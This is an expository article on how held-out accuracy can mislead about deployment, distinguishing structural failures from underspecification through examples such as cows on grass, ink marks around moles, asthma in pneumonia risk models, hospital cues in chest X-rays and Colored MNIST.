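# Structural failures in machine learning: when test accuracy conflicts with the behaviour needed in deployment

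## What does accuracy on held-out data promise about deployment?

In supervised machine learning, a program learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs, such as photographs with the names of animals or patient records with diagnoses. Developers usually judge the resulting model by its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. A model can score very well on this test and still go wrong in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes structural failure, where no top-scoring model behaves as required, from underspecification, where some do but held-out accuracy does not show which.

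### Risk and empirical risk

Training produces a predictor, a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a label $f(x)$. The training distribution $P$ is how often each pair of input and correct label occurs where the developers gathered their data. The deployment distribution $Q$ is how often each pair occurs where people use the predictor.

A loss function $\ell$ puts a cost on each prediction, given the correct label. The plainest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Risk is the expected loss over a distribution:

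$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

With the plain loss, the risk is the error rate. Replacing $P$ with $Q$ gives the risk in deployment, $R_Q(f)$, which users care about but developers can rarely measure beforehand.

Nobody can compute $R_P(f)$ exactly either, because developers hold only a finite sample $S$ from $P$. What they can compute is the average loss on that sample, the empirical risk $R_S(f)$. Empirical risk minimisation is the search, within some class of functions (all neural networks of a given design, say), for the one whose empirical risk is lowest. Most supervised training is a version of this search. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, makes its weak point visible with an identity that looks too trivial to be useful:

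$$R_P(f) = R_S(f) + \big(R_P(f) - R_S(f)\big)$$

Training reduces the first term on the right, the empirical risk, but the bracketed term, the generalisation gap, may stay large. A predictor that memorises its training examples has an empirical risk of zero and may be useless on new examples.

### What a random split establishes

The usual remedy is to shuffle the data, train on one part and compute the loss on the other. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the whole field as turning on this "one simple trick". It works because the held-out examples come independently from the same distribution as the training data (statisticians abbreviate "independent and identically distributed" to iid) and because the predictor took no shape from them. Their average loss is then an unbiased estimate of $R_P(f)$. For losses between 0 and 1 and a test set of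 $n$ examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{R}(f) - R_P(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 test examples, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy on $P$ with at least 95% probability. This margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The inequality holds regardless of how the predictor works, whether it is a rule with three parameters or a network with billions, which explains much of the method's appeal. For the same reason, the score doesn't show which properties of the input the predictor uses.

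*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of how test scores support scientific claims, gives sufficient conditions for inferring a model's risk from its test score. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be an iid sample, and there must be enough of them. Independence is the hardest condition to maintain in practice. Researchers reuse popular test sets tens of thousands of times, adjusting their models in response to earlier scores, but the Hoeffding guarantee assumes that the predictor was fixed before anyone looked at the test data.

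In 2019 Recht and colleagues tested whether years of tuning to the same test set had inflated accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They built a new test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, though their ranking hardly changed. The drop was smaller for newer models, which would not be expected if tuning to the old test set had caused it. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were collected. On this explanation, a careful attempt to sample $P$ again produced a slightly different distribution, and that difference alone lowered accuracy by more than ten per cent.

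Accuracy on held-out data supports only a narrow conclusion, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contract about the predictor's aggregate performance on future data from $P$. Because the contract concerns aggregate performance, a predictor with 95% accuracy could be wrong for every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data and right for everyone else. The contract also covers only one trained predictor. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), which examines how benchmarks estimate performance, distinguishes the risk of a single predictor from the expected risk of the learning algorithm, averaged over different training samples and over the random choices made during training. Running the same training program again produces another predictor with its own risk. The contract does not extend to $Q$ unless someone has a separate reason to think that $Q$ resembles $P$.

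### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows in the training data stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

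Suppose one rule classifies animals by shape and gets nine in ten right on any background. Its mistakes are on animals seen from behind. Another rule uses only the background, labelling an image "cow" if it shows grass and "camel" if it shows sand.

| Photograph | Share of $P$ | Share of $Q$ | Accuracy of shape rule | Accuracy of background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | 25% | 90% | 100% |
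| Cow on sand | 5% | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Camel on sand | 45% | 25% | 90% | 100% |
| Camel on grass | 5% | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| **All, on $P$** | | | **90%** | **90%** |
| **All, on $Q$** | | | **90%** | **50%** |

The two rules are equally accurate on held-out photographs from $P$, and a larger test set would only confirm this more precisely. On $Q$, the background rule does no better than chance. Its accuracy always equals the share of animals standing on their usual ground, so it would be right one time in ten if a deployment reversed the pattern of the training data. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds synthetic datasets from the same four groups to test whether learning algorithms learn to use the animal or the background.

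The cow part of the example has a basis in real photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

Three pictures are weak evidence, but the main experiment in that work was much better controlled. It used motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, which stay in one place and so record one background each. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier of 15 animal classes on images from ten locations, then tested it on images from other days at those locations and from nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so a different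 set of animals probably does not explain the gap. The background may not explain all of it either. Cropping each image to a box around the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than twice that at the familiar ones.

### Stable features and spurious associations

Shape in the example is a stable feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in training and in deployment. Other papers call this an "invariant" or "core" feature. The link between grass and cows is a spurious association, one that holds in the training data and fails in some setting that matters. The association is still real, since cows do stand on grass more often than camels do, and a predictor that uses this fact on data from $P$ makes no statistical mistake. Calling it spurious reflects a judgement about where people will use the predictor. Background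 might be a good clue for a system that only sees photographs from the same farms and deserts.

Held-out data from $P$ cannot show which features are stable. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or look at the position. All three pass an iid test. A small fully connected network learned the position rule, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. The paper defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on iid tests but fails on data from a different distribution.

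Shuffling the data before splitting it makes the held-out estimate valid, but it also discards evidence about which correlations vary between sources. In a hypothetical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another do. Comparing the two collections reveals that the link between cows and green backgrounds varies. If we pool them in equal numbers and shuffle, that variation disappears, because about 85% of the cow pictures show pasture in both the training and test sets. The original data for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, also came from different writers under different conditions. The people who prepared the benchmark mixed the writers across the training and test sets, which hid whatever had been constant from one writer to the next.

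### Two ways for the data to change

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how common each input is and $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely each label is given the input. Either factor can change between $P$ and $Q$.

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Under concept shift, the relation changes, so the correct prediction for the same input changes too. For example, according to *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), two patients with identical records can have different prospects at different hospitals, because standards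 of care differ or because the records leave out something relevant, such as a genetic alteration.

That last cause, the missing variable, seems to be common in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 169 pairs of training and deployment populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of the pairs, more than half of the loss came from a change in the relation between features and label. One of their models, trained on Californian census data, predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding one column that recorded how well a person speaks English shrank the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1. The researchers expect such changes to be rarer in image recognition, where a photograph usually contains what a person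 needs to label it.

The distinction therefore depends on which features are considered, as the cow example also shows. A whole photograph of a cow shows a cow whatever the background, so for whole photographs only the frequencies have changed. (This case also fits what *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift, where fixed groups change their shares of the total.) For a predictor that uses only the background, the relation between background and label has changed, because the probability of "cow" given grass is 90% under $P$ and 50% under $Q$.

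Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the training distribution does not determine $p(y \mid x)$ for inputs that appear only in deployment, so the usual measure of concept shift can take any value. Their replacement matches deployment inputs to nearby training inputs and compares the labels within each match. When the daytime model is used at night, that the relation between inputs and labels stayed the same is therefore an assumption that the training data cannot confirm.

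### Stress tests

An iid test doesn't show whether a model will behave as needed in deployment, so developers who need a particular behaviour have to test for it directly. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of these direct tests, called stress tests.

A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature and compares accuracy across the parts. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report such a test of models that recognise skin conditions from photographs, with patients grouped by estimated skin type. In the cow example, this test would expose the background rule without any data from $Q$, because the rule gets every cow on sand wrong and 5% of the held-out photographs show one. But someone must first record the backgrounds, and small groups give rough estimates. Only about 500 of 10,000 test photographs would show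 cows on sand, which widens the margin of error from 1.4 points to about 6.

A shifted test measures average accuracy on data that differ from $P$ in a chosen way. For example, D'Amour and Heller tested models that detect diabetic eye disease on retinal images from a type of camera absent from training. The tests on wildlife cameras at unfamiliar sites were also shifted tests. But average accuracy may not show which property of the input caused the errors.

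A contrastive test runs a model on an input and an altered copy of it, and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Fairness researchers use it on language models, for example by swapping the gender of the person in a sentence about a job and comparing the two predictions. For the cows, a tester would paste the same animal onto grass and then onto sand. The background rule would change its answer every time. A predictor that always answered "camel" would pass, so the result means little unless the tester also knows the predictor's accuracy.

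## How does a structural failure differ from underspecification?

A failed stress test shows that a model lacks a behaviour its users need, but not whether another model, equally accurate on held-out data, would have passed. If such a model exists, developers can look for it without giving up accuracy on $P$. Otherwise, they must accept lower accuracy or change the data or the task.

### The structural-conflict view

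A common explanation of these failures is that accuracy on $P$ conflicts with good behaviour in deployment. The causal structure may differ between the two settings, or data collection may have favoured some cases over others. The most accurate predictor on $P$ then has to use a spurious association. D'Amour and colleagues call this the structural-conflict view. They accept that it explains some failures, but not all.

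In the experiments in "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning", models that differed only in arbitrary details, such as the random seed, had nearly equal accuracy on $P$ but behaved quite differently under stress tests. If structural failure explained every defect, models with the same training procedure should show the same defects. When one of two equally accurate models avoids a defect, accuracy on $P$ cannot have required it.

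D'Amour and colleagues distinguish structural failures from underspecification. In a structural failure, a predictor with the required behaviour cannot be optimal on the training distribution $P$, because it ignores features that improve accuracy on $P$ but mislead elsewhere. When the problem is underspecification, such a predictor could be as accurate on $P$ as any other, but $P$ does not contain enough information to single it out. They expect underspecification in many perception tasks, where the relevant part of the input is enough to recover the label with near certainty.

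They also link underspecification to a "lack of positivity", a term from causal inference. Positivity means that every relevant combination of circumstances has some chance of occurring. The stars-and-moons task lacked it because shape and position never conflicted in the training pictures. Positivity does hold in the cow example, where one animal in ten stands on the unusual ground.

### A restatement with sets

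D'Amour and colleagues draw this distinction in words. Restating it with sets makes it easier to apply. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the model class. The near-optimal set holds every predictor whose risk on $P$ is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best:

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \tau\}$$

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the predictors in $\mathcal{F}$ that behave as required, and suppose that training returns a member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ that is not in $\mathcal{C}$. The failure is structural if $\mathcal{F}^*$ and $\mathcal{C}$ have no member in common. It is one of underspecification if they do overlap and training missed the overlap. (A predictor outside $\mathcal{F}^*$ already does badly on held-out data, so neither term applies.)

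The same test works with the iid cost, the accuracy on $P$ that developers must give up to get the behaviour. In terms of risk, it is

$$\kappa = \min_{f \in \mathcal{C}} R_P(f) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(f)$$

and the failure is structural exactly when $\kappa > \tau$.

Whether a failure is structural or due to underspecification depends on the tolerance, the model class and the requirement, as an extension of the cow example shows. Suppose that one animal in five faces away from the camera, regardless of the background. The shape rule classifies all the other animals correctly and guesses on these, which gives its 90% accuracy. A mixed rule uses shape unless the animal faces away, in which case it uses the background.

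| Rule | Accuracy on $P$ | Accuracy on $Q$ | Accuracy with the training pattern reversed | Can the background change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% | No |
| Background | 90% | 50% | 10% | Yes |
| Mixed | 98% | 90% | 82% | Yes |

Suppose the requirement is that the background must never change the answer. If the model class contains only the shape and background rules, both are optimal on $P$, and ending up with the background rule is a case of underspecification. Adding the mixed rule to the class raises the best accuracy to 98%. The shape rule is still the best one that meets the requirement, so the iid cost rises to 8 percentage points. The failure is then structural if the tolerance is one point, but counts as underspecification if the tolerance is ten. A larger class might contain a rule that recognises cows and camels from behind. If that rule reached 98%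 without using the background, the iid cost would fall back to zero.

The answer also depends on what users require. If they need only 90% accuracy on $Q$, the mixed rule passes and there is no failure to classify. If they also need 90% accuracy on cases where the training pattern is reversed, the rule fails, because its accuracy on those cases is 82%.

The tolerance has to be chosen, since the mathematics doesn't fix it. It should reflect how much accuracy users wouldn't mind losing, and making it smaller than the test set can measure is not useful. As a further check, D'Amour and colleagues look at whether stress-test results closely follow small differences in iid accuracy. If so, they take this as a sign that $\mathcal{F}^*$ is too broad and includes models that are not really equivalent on $P$.

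Retraining a model several times can show that a failure comes from underspecification, but not that it is structural. If some runs pass the stress test and others fail at equal accuracy, the failures come from underspecification. If every run fails, the failure may be structural, or the training method may lead every run to the same shortcut, such as position in the stars-and-moons task. One near-optimal predictor with the required behaviour is enough to rule out a structural failure, but showing that a failure is structural requires an argument about every predictor in $\mathcal{F}^*$.

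### Ink marks around moles

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether these marks affect a neural network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The network was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified skin images. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the marked images to remove the ink. In the table, sensitivity is the share of melanomas the network detected, and specificity is the share of benign moles it correctly cleared.

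| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 benign moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

False alarms more than tripled when the lesions were marked with ink, and the gain in sensitivity was one extra melanoma detected. The lesions were the same each time, so the ink is very probably the cause. Results were better on cropped images than even on unmarked ones, so other things around the lesion may also have mattered.

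Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common around melanomas in the training images. D'Amour and colleagues explain why even a perfect learner might then use it. A doctor's decision to mark a lesion may depend on information missing from the photograph, such as the patient's history. If two lesions otherwise look identical, the marked one is then more likely to be cancer, so a predictor that ignores ink loses accuracy on $P$. In deployment, the network is supposed to help with that decision, so nobody has yet made the judgement that made ink informative. In the experiment, every lesion had ink, so the marks carried no information.

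The experiment shows that this network responds to ink, but not that every near-optimal predictor must. That depends on whether ink adds any information beyond what the lesion itself provides, and D'Amour and colleagues say only that it "may". On cropped images, the network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random melanoma above a random benign mole, was 0.993, which leaves little room for improvement. With only 23 melanomas, this is weak evidence about the training distribution. But if lesions alone were nearly as informative in that distribution as in the cropped images, a predictor that ignored ink would be near-optimal, and the textbook example of a structural failure would be a case of underspecification.

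A developer with the training data could test whether the failure is structural by training a second network on images with the ink cropped out and comparing the two networks on held-out data from $P$. If the second network did as well, the failure would not be structural. If it did clearly worse, the failure would more likely be structural, provided that cropping removed nothing else useful and training worked equally well both times.

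### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The asthma case is a stronger example because the reason for the association is known. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

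The pattern in the data was real. Asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk on the case, other patients might also reach care more slowly.

In the version of the data that Caruana and colleagues analysed, 46 features describe each patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but none records the treatment that followed. Asthma therefore stands in for intensive care. Held-out patients from the same hospitals had the same pattern of care, so a predictor that uses asthma does better on the test. But the label records whether a patient died under the treatment they received, while the hospital needs to know what would happen if it sent them home. These outcomes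 are very different for asthmatics, because a hospital that followed the prediction would withhold the care that had made their risk low.

Very different methods learned the same pattern, as the structural-conflict view predicts. In the original project, both the rule learner and logistic regression learned it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found it again with an additive model, which lets people inspect each feature's contribution. The original team assumed that its neural networks had learned it too. The networks were the most accurate models, but the team judged them too risky for patients because nobody could tell what other such patterns they had learned.

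The tolerance matters even here. The later study compared five methods on 14,199 patients, and their AUCs ranged from 0.843 to 0.857. Asthma is one of 46 features, so ignoring it might reduce overall performance very little. If the reduction is above zero but below the tolerance, the set definition classifies the failure as underspecification, even though every method that anyone could inspect made the same mistake. The harm also falls on one group, so an average over all patients is a poor measure of it.

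### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Pneumonia detection from chest X-rays is harder to classify as a structural failure or as underspecification. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A separate network identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia on the combined data. The pneumonia network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from them, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

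To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates led the network to use the hospital, the researchers built new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both sources had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC was 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases. Making the hospital informative raised the AUC on $P$ by 0.16. To match that gain, a predictor that ignored the hospital would have to read lungs far better than the network trained with equal rates did, which points to a structural failure.

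We can't be sure without knowing whether the lungs in the image determine the label, and they may not. Zech and colleagues note that a diagnosis of pneumonia also depends on symptoms and history. The labels came from written radiology reports, and the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Two identical X-rays could therefore get different labels at the two hospitals, and knowing the hospital would then help even a model that read the lungs perfectly to predict the label.

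One would also need to know what users require. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 looks like a failure if the network has to perform as well in Indiana as it did on the held-out images. But networks trained on a single source scored only 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, so the combined network had the highest estimated score of the three there, though the margins of error overlap. Within Mount Sinai and within NIH, it ranked patients about as well as each source's own network. A hospital that only needs to rank its own patients might not consider this a failure.

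*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a more extreme version of the problem. Several research groups had taken all their COVID-positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Anything that identified the source also gave the diagnosis, so the assumption of positivity failed completely. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Swapping the small markers that show left and right on an X-ray changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size.

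When an image's source perfectly predicts its label, the type of failure depends on whether a network could do nearly as well using the lungs alone. In one dataset, most positive images came from figures in scientific publications, which were probably selected to show visible disease. A network that used only the lungs might get a nearly perfect score on that dataset, in which case the failure would be underspecification. In the other dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, the positive labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. A network could identify those patients only by using a cue from outside the lungs, which would make the failure structural.

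Cropping could settle the matter for ink, but not for these images, because Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify where it came from. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts. A good result at a new hospital does not prove that a network bases its diagnosis on the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either may correlate with the diagnosis there too.

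### Other names for these failures

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut learning" for both kinds of failure, but their diagram of decision rules shows only underspecification, because it places the intended solution among the rules that pass an iid test. In a structural failure, the intended solution would lie outside that group, at least for a small tolerance. This may well be the case for the hospital X-rays, which are among their examples. They also list older names for related problems, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

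*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) mentions other terms used in medical research, including "artifacts", "bias" and "hidden stratification", and says that this variety makes related work hard to find. Its example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Classifiers for collapsed lungs did worse when the researchers left out images with drains. A drain could be a reliable cue at every hospital and still be useless for detecting collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet.

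The closest equivalent to "structural failure" is "misspecification" as used by Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They represent each model as a point on a graph, with iid accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on shifted data on the vertical axis. Under underspecification, the points can form a vertical line because models with equal iid accuracy differ on the shifted data. Under misspecification, the points slope downwards, so the model with the highest iid accuracy is not the most accurate on shifted data. In statistics, however, "misspecification" usually means that the model class does not contain the process that generated the data. A structural failure can occur without that problem. For example, the mixed rule for cows is the best possible predictor on $P$ if an animal seen from behind offers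 no other clue.

Teney and colleagues also compare models with each other rather than with a requirement. When the training pattern is reversed, the shape rule is 90% accurate and the mixed rule is 82% accurate, although the mixed rule is better on $P$. This is misspecification by their definition. But if users need only 80% accuracy, the mixed rule is good enough, so there is no structural failure.

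## When must the most accurate predictor rely on a spurious association?

In the cow example, the background improved the best accuracy on $P$ only because some animals faced away from the camera, which hid their shapes. More generally, a predictor that uses only the stable features can be optimal on $P$ if those features hold all the information in the input about the label. Otherwise, using the additional information in the rest of the input lowers the risk on $P$, no matter how unreliable that information becomes elsewhere.

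### The information condition

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $\Phi(X)$ the stable features of the input. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call these features "fully informative" if, in every setting under consideration,

$$Y \perp X \mid \Phi(X)$$

This is a statement of conditional independence: for someone who knows the stable features, the rest of the input does not change the probability of any label. If it fails in at least one setting, the features are only "partially informative". (The full names are fully and partially informative invariant features.)

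Squared error shows most directly why this matters. The best prediction from the whole input is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, and the best one from the stable features is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$. Their risks on $P$ differ by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \Phi(X)])^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \Phi(X)])^2\big]$$

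The right-hand side is the average squared change in the prediction when the rest of the input becomes available. It is zero only if the rest never changes the prediction. For log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label, the corresponding gap is the conditional mutual information $I(Y;X\mid\Phi(X))$, measured in bits. This gap is zero exactly when the independence statement holds. Accuracy is a coarser measure, because it improves only if the extra information sometimes changes which label is most likely.

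Suppose users require a predictor to use only the stable features. If the model class contains both the best such predictor and the best predictor overall, the gap between them is the iid cost $\kappa$. A model class that is too simple can also create a conflict. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a model with little capacity will rely on a spurious association that is easier to express. If a class contained only rules based on the average colour of a photograph, its best member would use the background even if shape determined every label.

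The iid performance lost by ignoring a feature depends only on $P$, whereas the definition of full informativeness covers every setting. If developers coloured their training images at random, colour would not help predict the label on $P$, even if it did in another setting.

A correlation between a feature and the label is therefore not enough to create a conflict. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, a stable feature is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, while a spurious feature agrees with the label most of the time. A linear classifier makes no errors in training if its weight on the stable feature is positive and larger than the absolute value of its weight on the spurious feature. One such classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, so a model can make no errors on $P$ without using it. The others fail only when the spurious feature takes values far outside its training range,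 which makes this a case of underspecification. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states that empirical risk minimisation will use spurious features unless the training distribution contains no spurious correlations, which is too broad given this example.

The gain on $P$ has a counterpart in deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns models that choose an algorithm for a given problem, derives it for squared error. Take a trained predictor $h$, and let $\bar h$ be the same predictor averaged over the spurious feature at each value of the stable ones. If the spurious feature tells us nothing more about the label in deployment, then

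$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(h-Y)^2]=\mathbb{E}_Q[(\bar h-Y)^2]+\mathbb{E}_Q[(h-\bar h)^2]$$

If the spurious feature no longer adds any information about the target beyond what the stable features provide, all the variation it causes in the predictions becomes extra error. A feature that is only less reliable than before may still reduce error overall.

### Where the extra information comes from

The most obvious reason is that the stable features lack information needed to predict the label. Ahuja and colleagues expect the stable features to be fully informative in most datasets labelled by people, because annotators look at the object and ignore its surroundings. They make an exception for blurred objects, where annotators may rely on the background themselves. The pneumonia records did not include the treatment, which asthma helped to predict.

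How the labels were made therefore helps to show whether the most accurate predictor must rely on a spurious association. Annotators who label a photograph by looking at it can only use what is in the photograph. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The biopsy may reveal a tumour that the visible anatomy leaves uncertain, and any other clue in the image can then improve the prediction.

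Random label errors don't create a conflict by themselves, although label noise is often listed as a cause too. In one of the models that Ahuja and colleagues analyse, each label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half, independently of all the features. The best achievable error rises to that probability, but the stable features stay fully informative because nothing else in the input helps to predict the flips. A conflict arises when other features do help to predict them, as the hospital cues in the chest X-rays may have done.

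Information can also come from features that the label causes. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Both the reviewer's opinion and the film's genre affect the text. Suppose that the comedian Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres. His name then predicts a high rating for a comedy and a low one for other films, so a model can predict ratings more accurately by inferring the genre. Words of praise are also effects of the reviewer's opinion, but they probably mean much the same in reviews of any genre, so being an effect of the label does not by itself make a feature unstable.

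A hidden common cause can link a feature to the label even when neither affects the other. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will receive. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be more likely to click "helpful". A positive tone then predicts more votes, although making a review more positive might not earn it more. The association would change if the shop sold fewer books.

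The last source is the selection of the data. In another example from Veitch and colleagues, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror predicts a high score within the dataset. Bayes' rule gives the general effect:

$$P(y \mid x, \text{kept}) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(\text{kept} \mid x, y)$$

When the chance of keeping an example depends on both its label and its genre, selection makes genre informative about the label. But selection can only reweight labels that were already possible. If the stable features determine the label, $P(y\mid x)$ is 0 or 1, and selection doesn't change it.

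The same reasoning applies to the other sources. In each case, the stable features must leave some uncertainty that another feature helps resolve.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset, Colored MNIST, in which all these quantities are known. They labelled each MNIST image 0 if the digit was between 0 and 4, and 1 if it was between 5 and 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape matches the final label 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour matches the final label in 80% of the images in one training group and 90% in the other, or 85% when the groups are pooled equally. In the test data the association is reversed, and colour matches the label in only 10% of the images.

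Shape and colour err independently given the label, so we can multiply their probabilities. In training, both are right in $0.75\times0.85=63.75\%$ of images and both are wrong in $0.25\times0.15=3.75\%$, so they agree in 67.5%. They disagree in the other 32.5%, which consists of the 21.25% of images where only colour is right and the 11.25% where only shape is right.

| Images | Share | Following colour is correct | Following shape is correct |
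|---|---|---|---|
| Training, shape and colour agree | 67.5% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Training, they disagree | 32.5% | 65.4% | 34.6% |
| **Training, all** | | **85%** | **75%** |
| Test, shape and colour agree | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Test, they disagree | 70% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| **Test, all** | | **10%** | **75%** |

When shape and colour disagree, colour is more likely to be correct on $P$. Always following colour is therefore the most accurate rule, and no combination of the two can beat 85%. A predictor that ignores colour reaches at most 75%, so ignoring colour lowers the best achievable iid accuracy by 10 percentage points. The failure is structural for any tolerance below 10 points, and a larger training set would not change it.

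Real networks came close to these figures. Arjovsky and colleagues trained one in the ordinary way, and it was 87.4% accurate on the training groups and 17.1% on the test data. Its training accuracy is above the 85% ceiling, probably because it had memorised some of the training images. Its test accuracy suggests that it made some use of shape. Another network, trained on greyscale copies, scored 73.5% on the training groups and 73.0% on the test data.

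### The same digits with other causes

In this dataset the label causes the colour. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) made versions in which the association arises differently, to test invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to discard unstable features. These versions also show what the information condition does and does not require.

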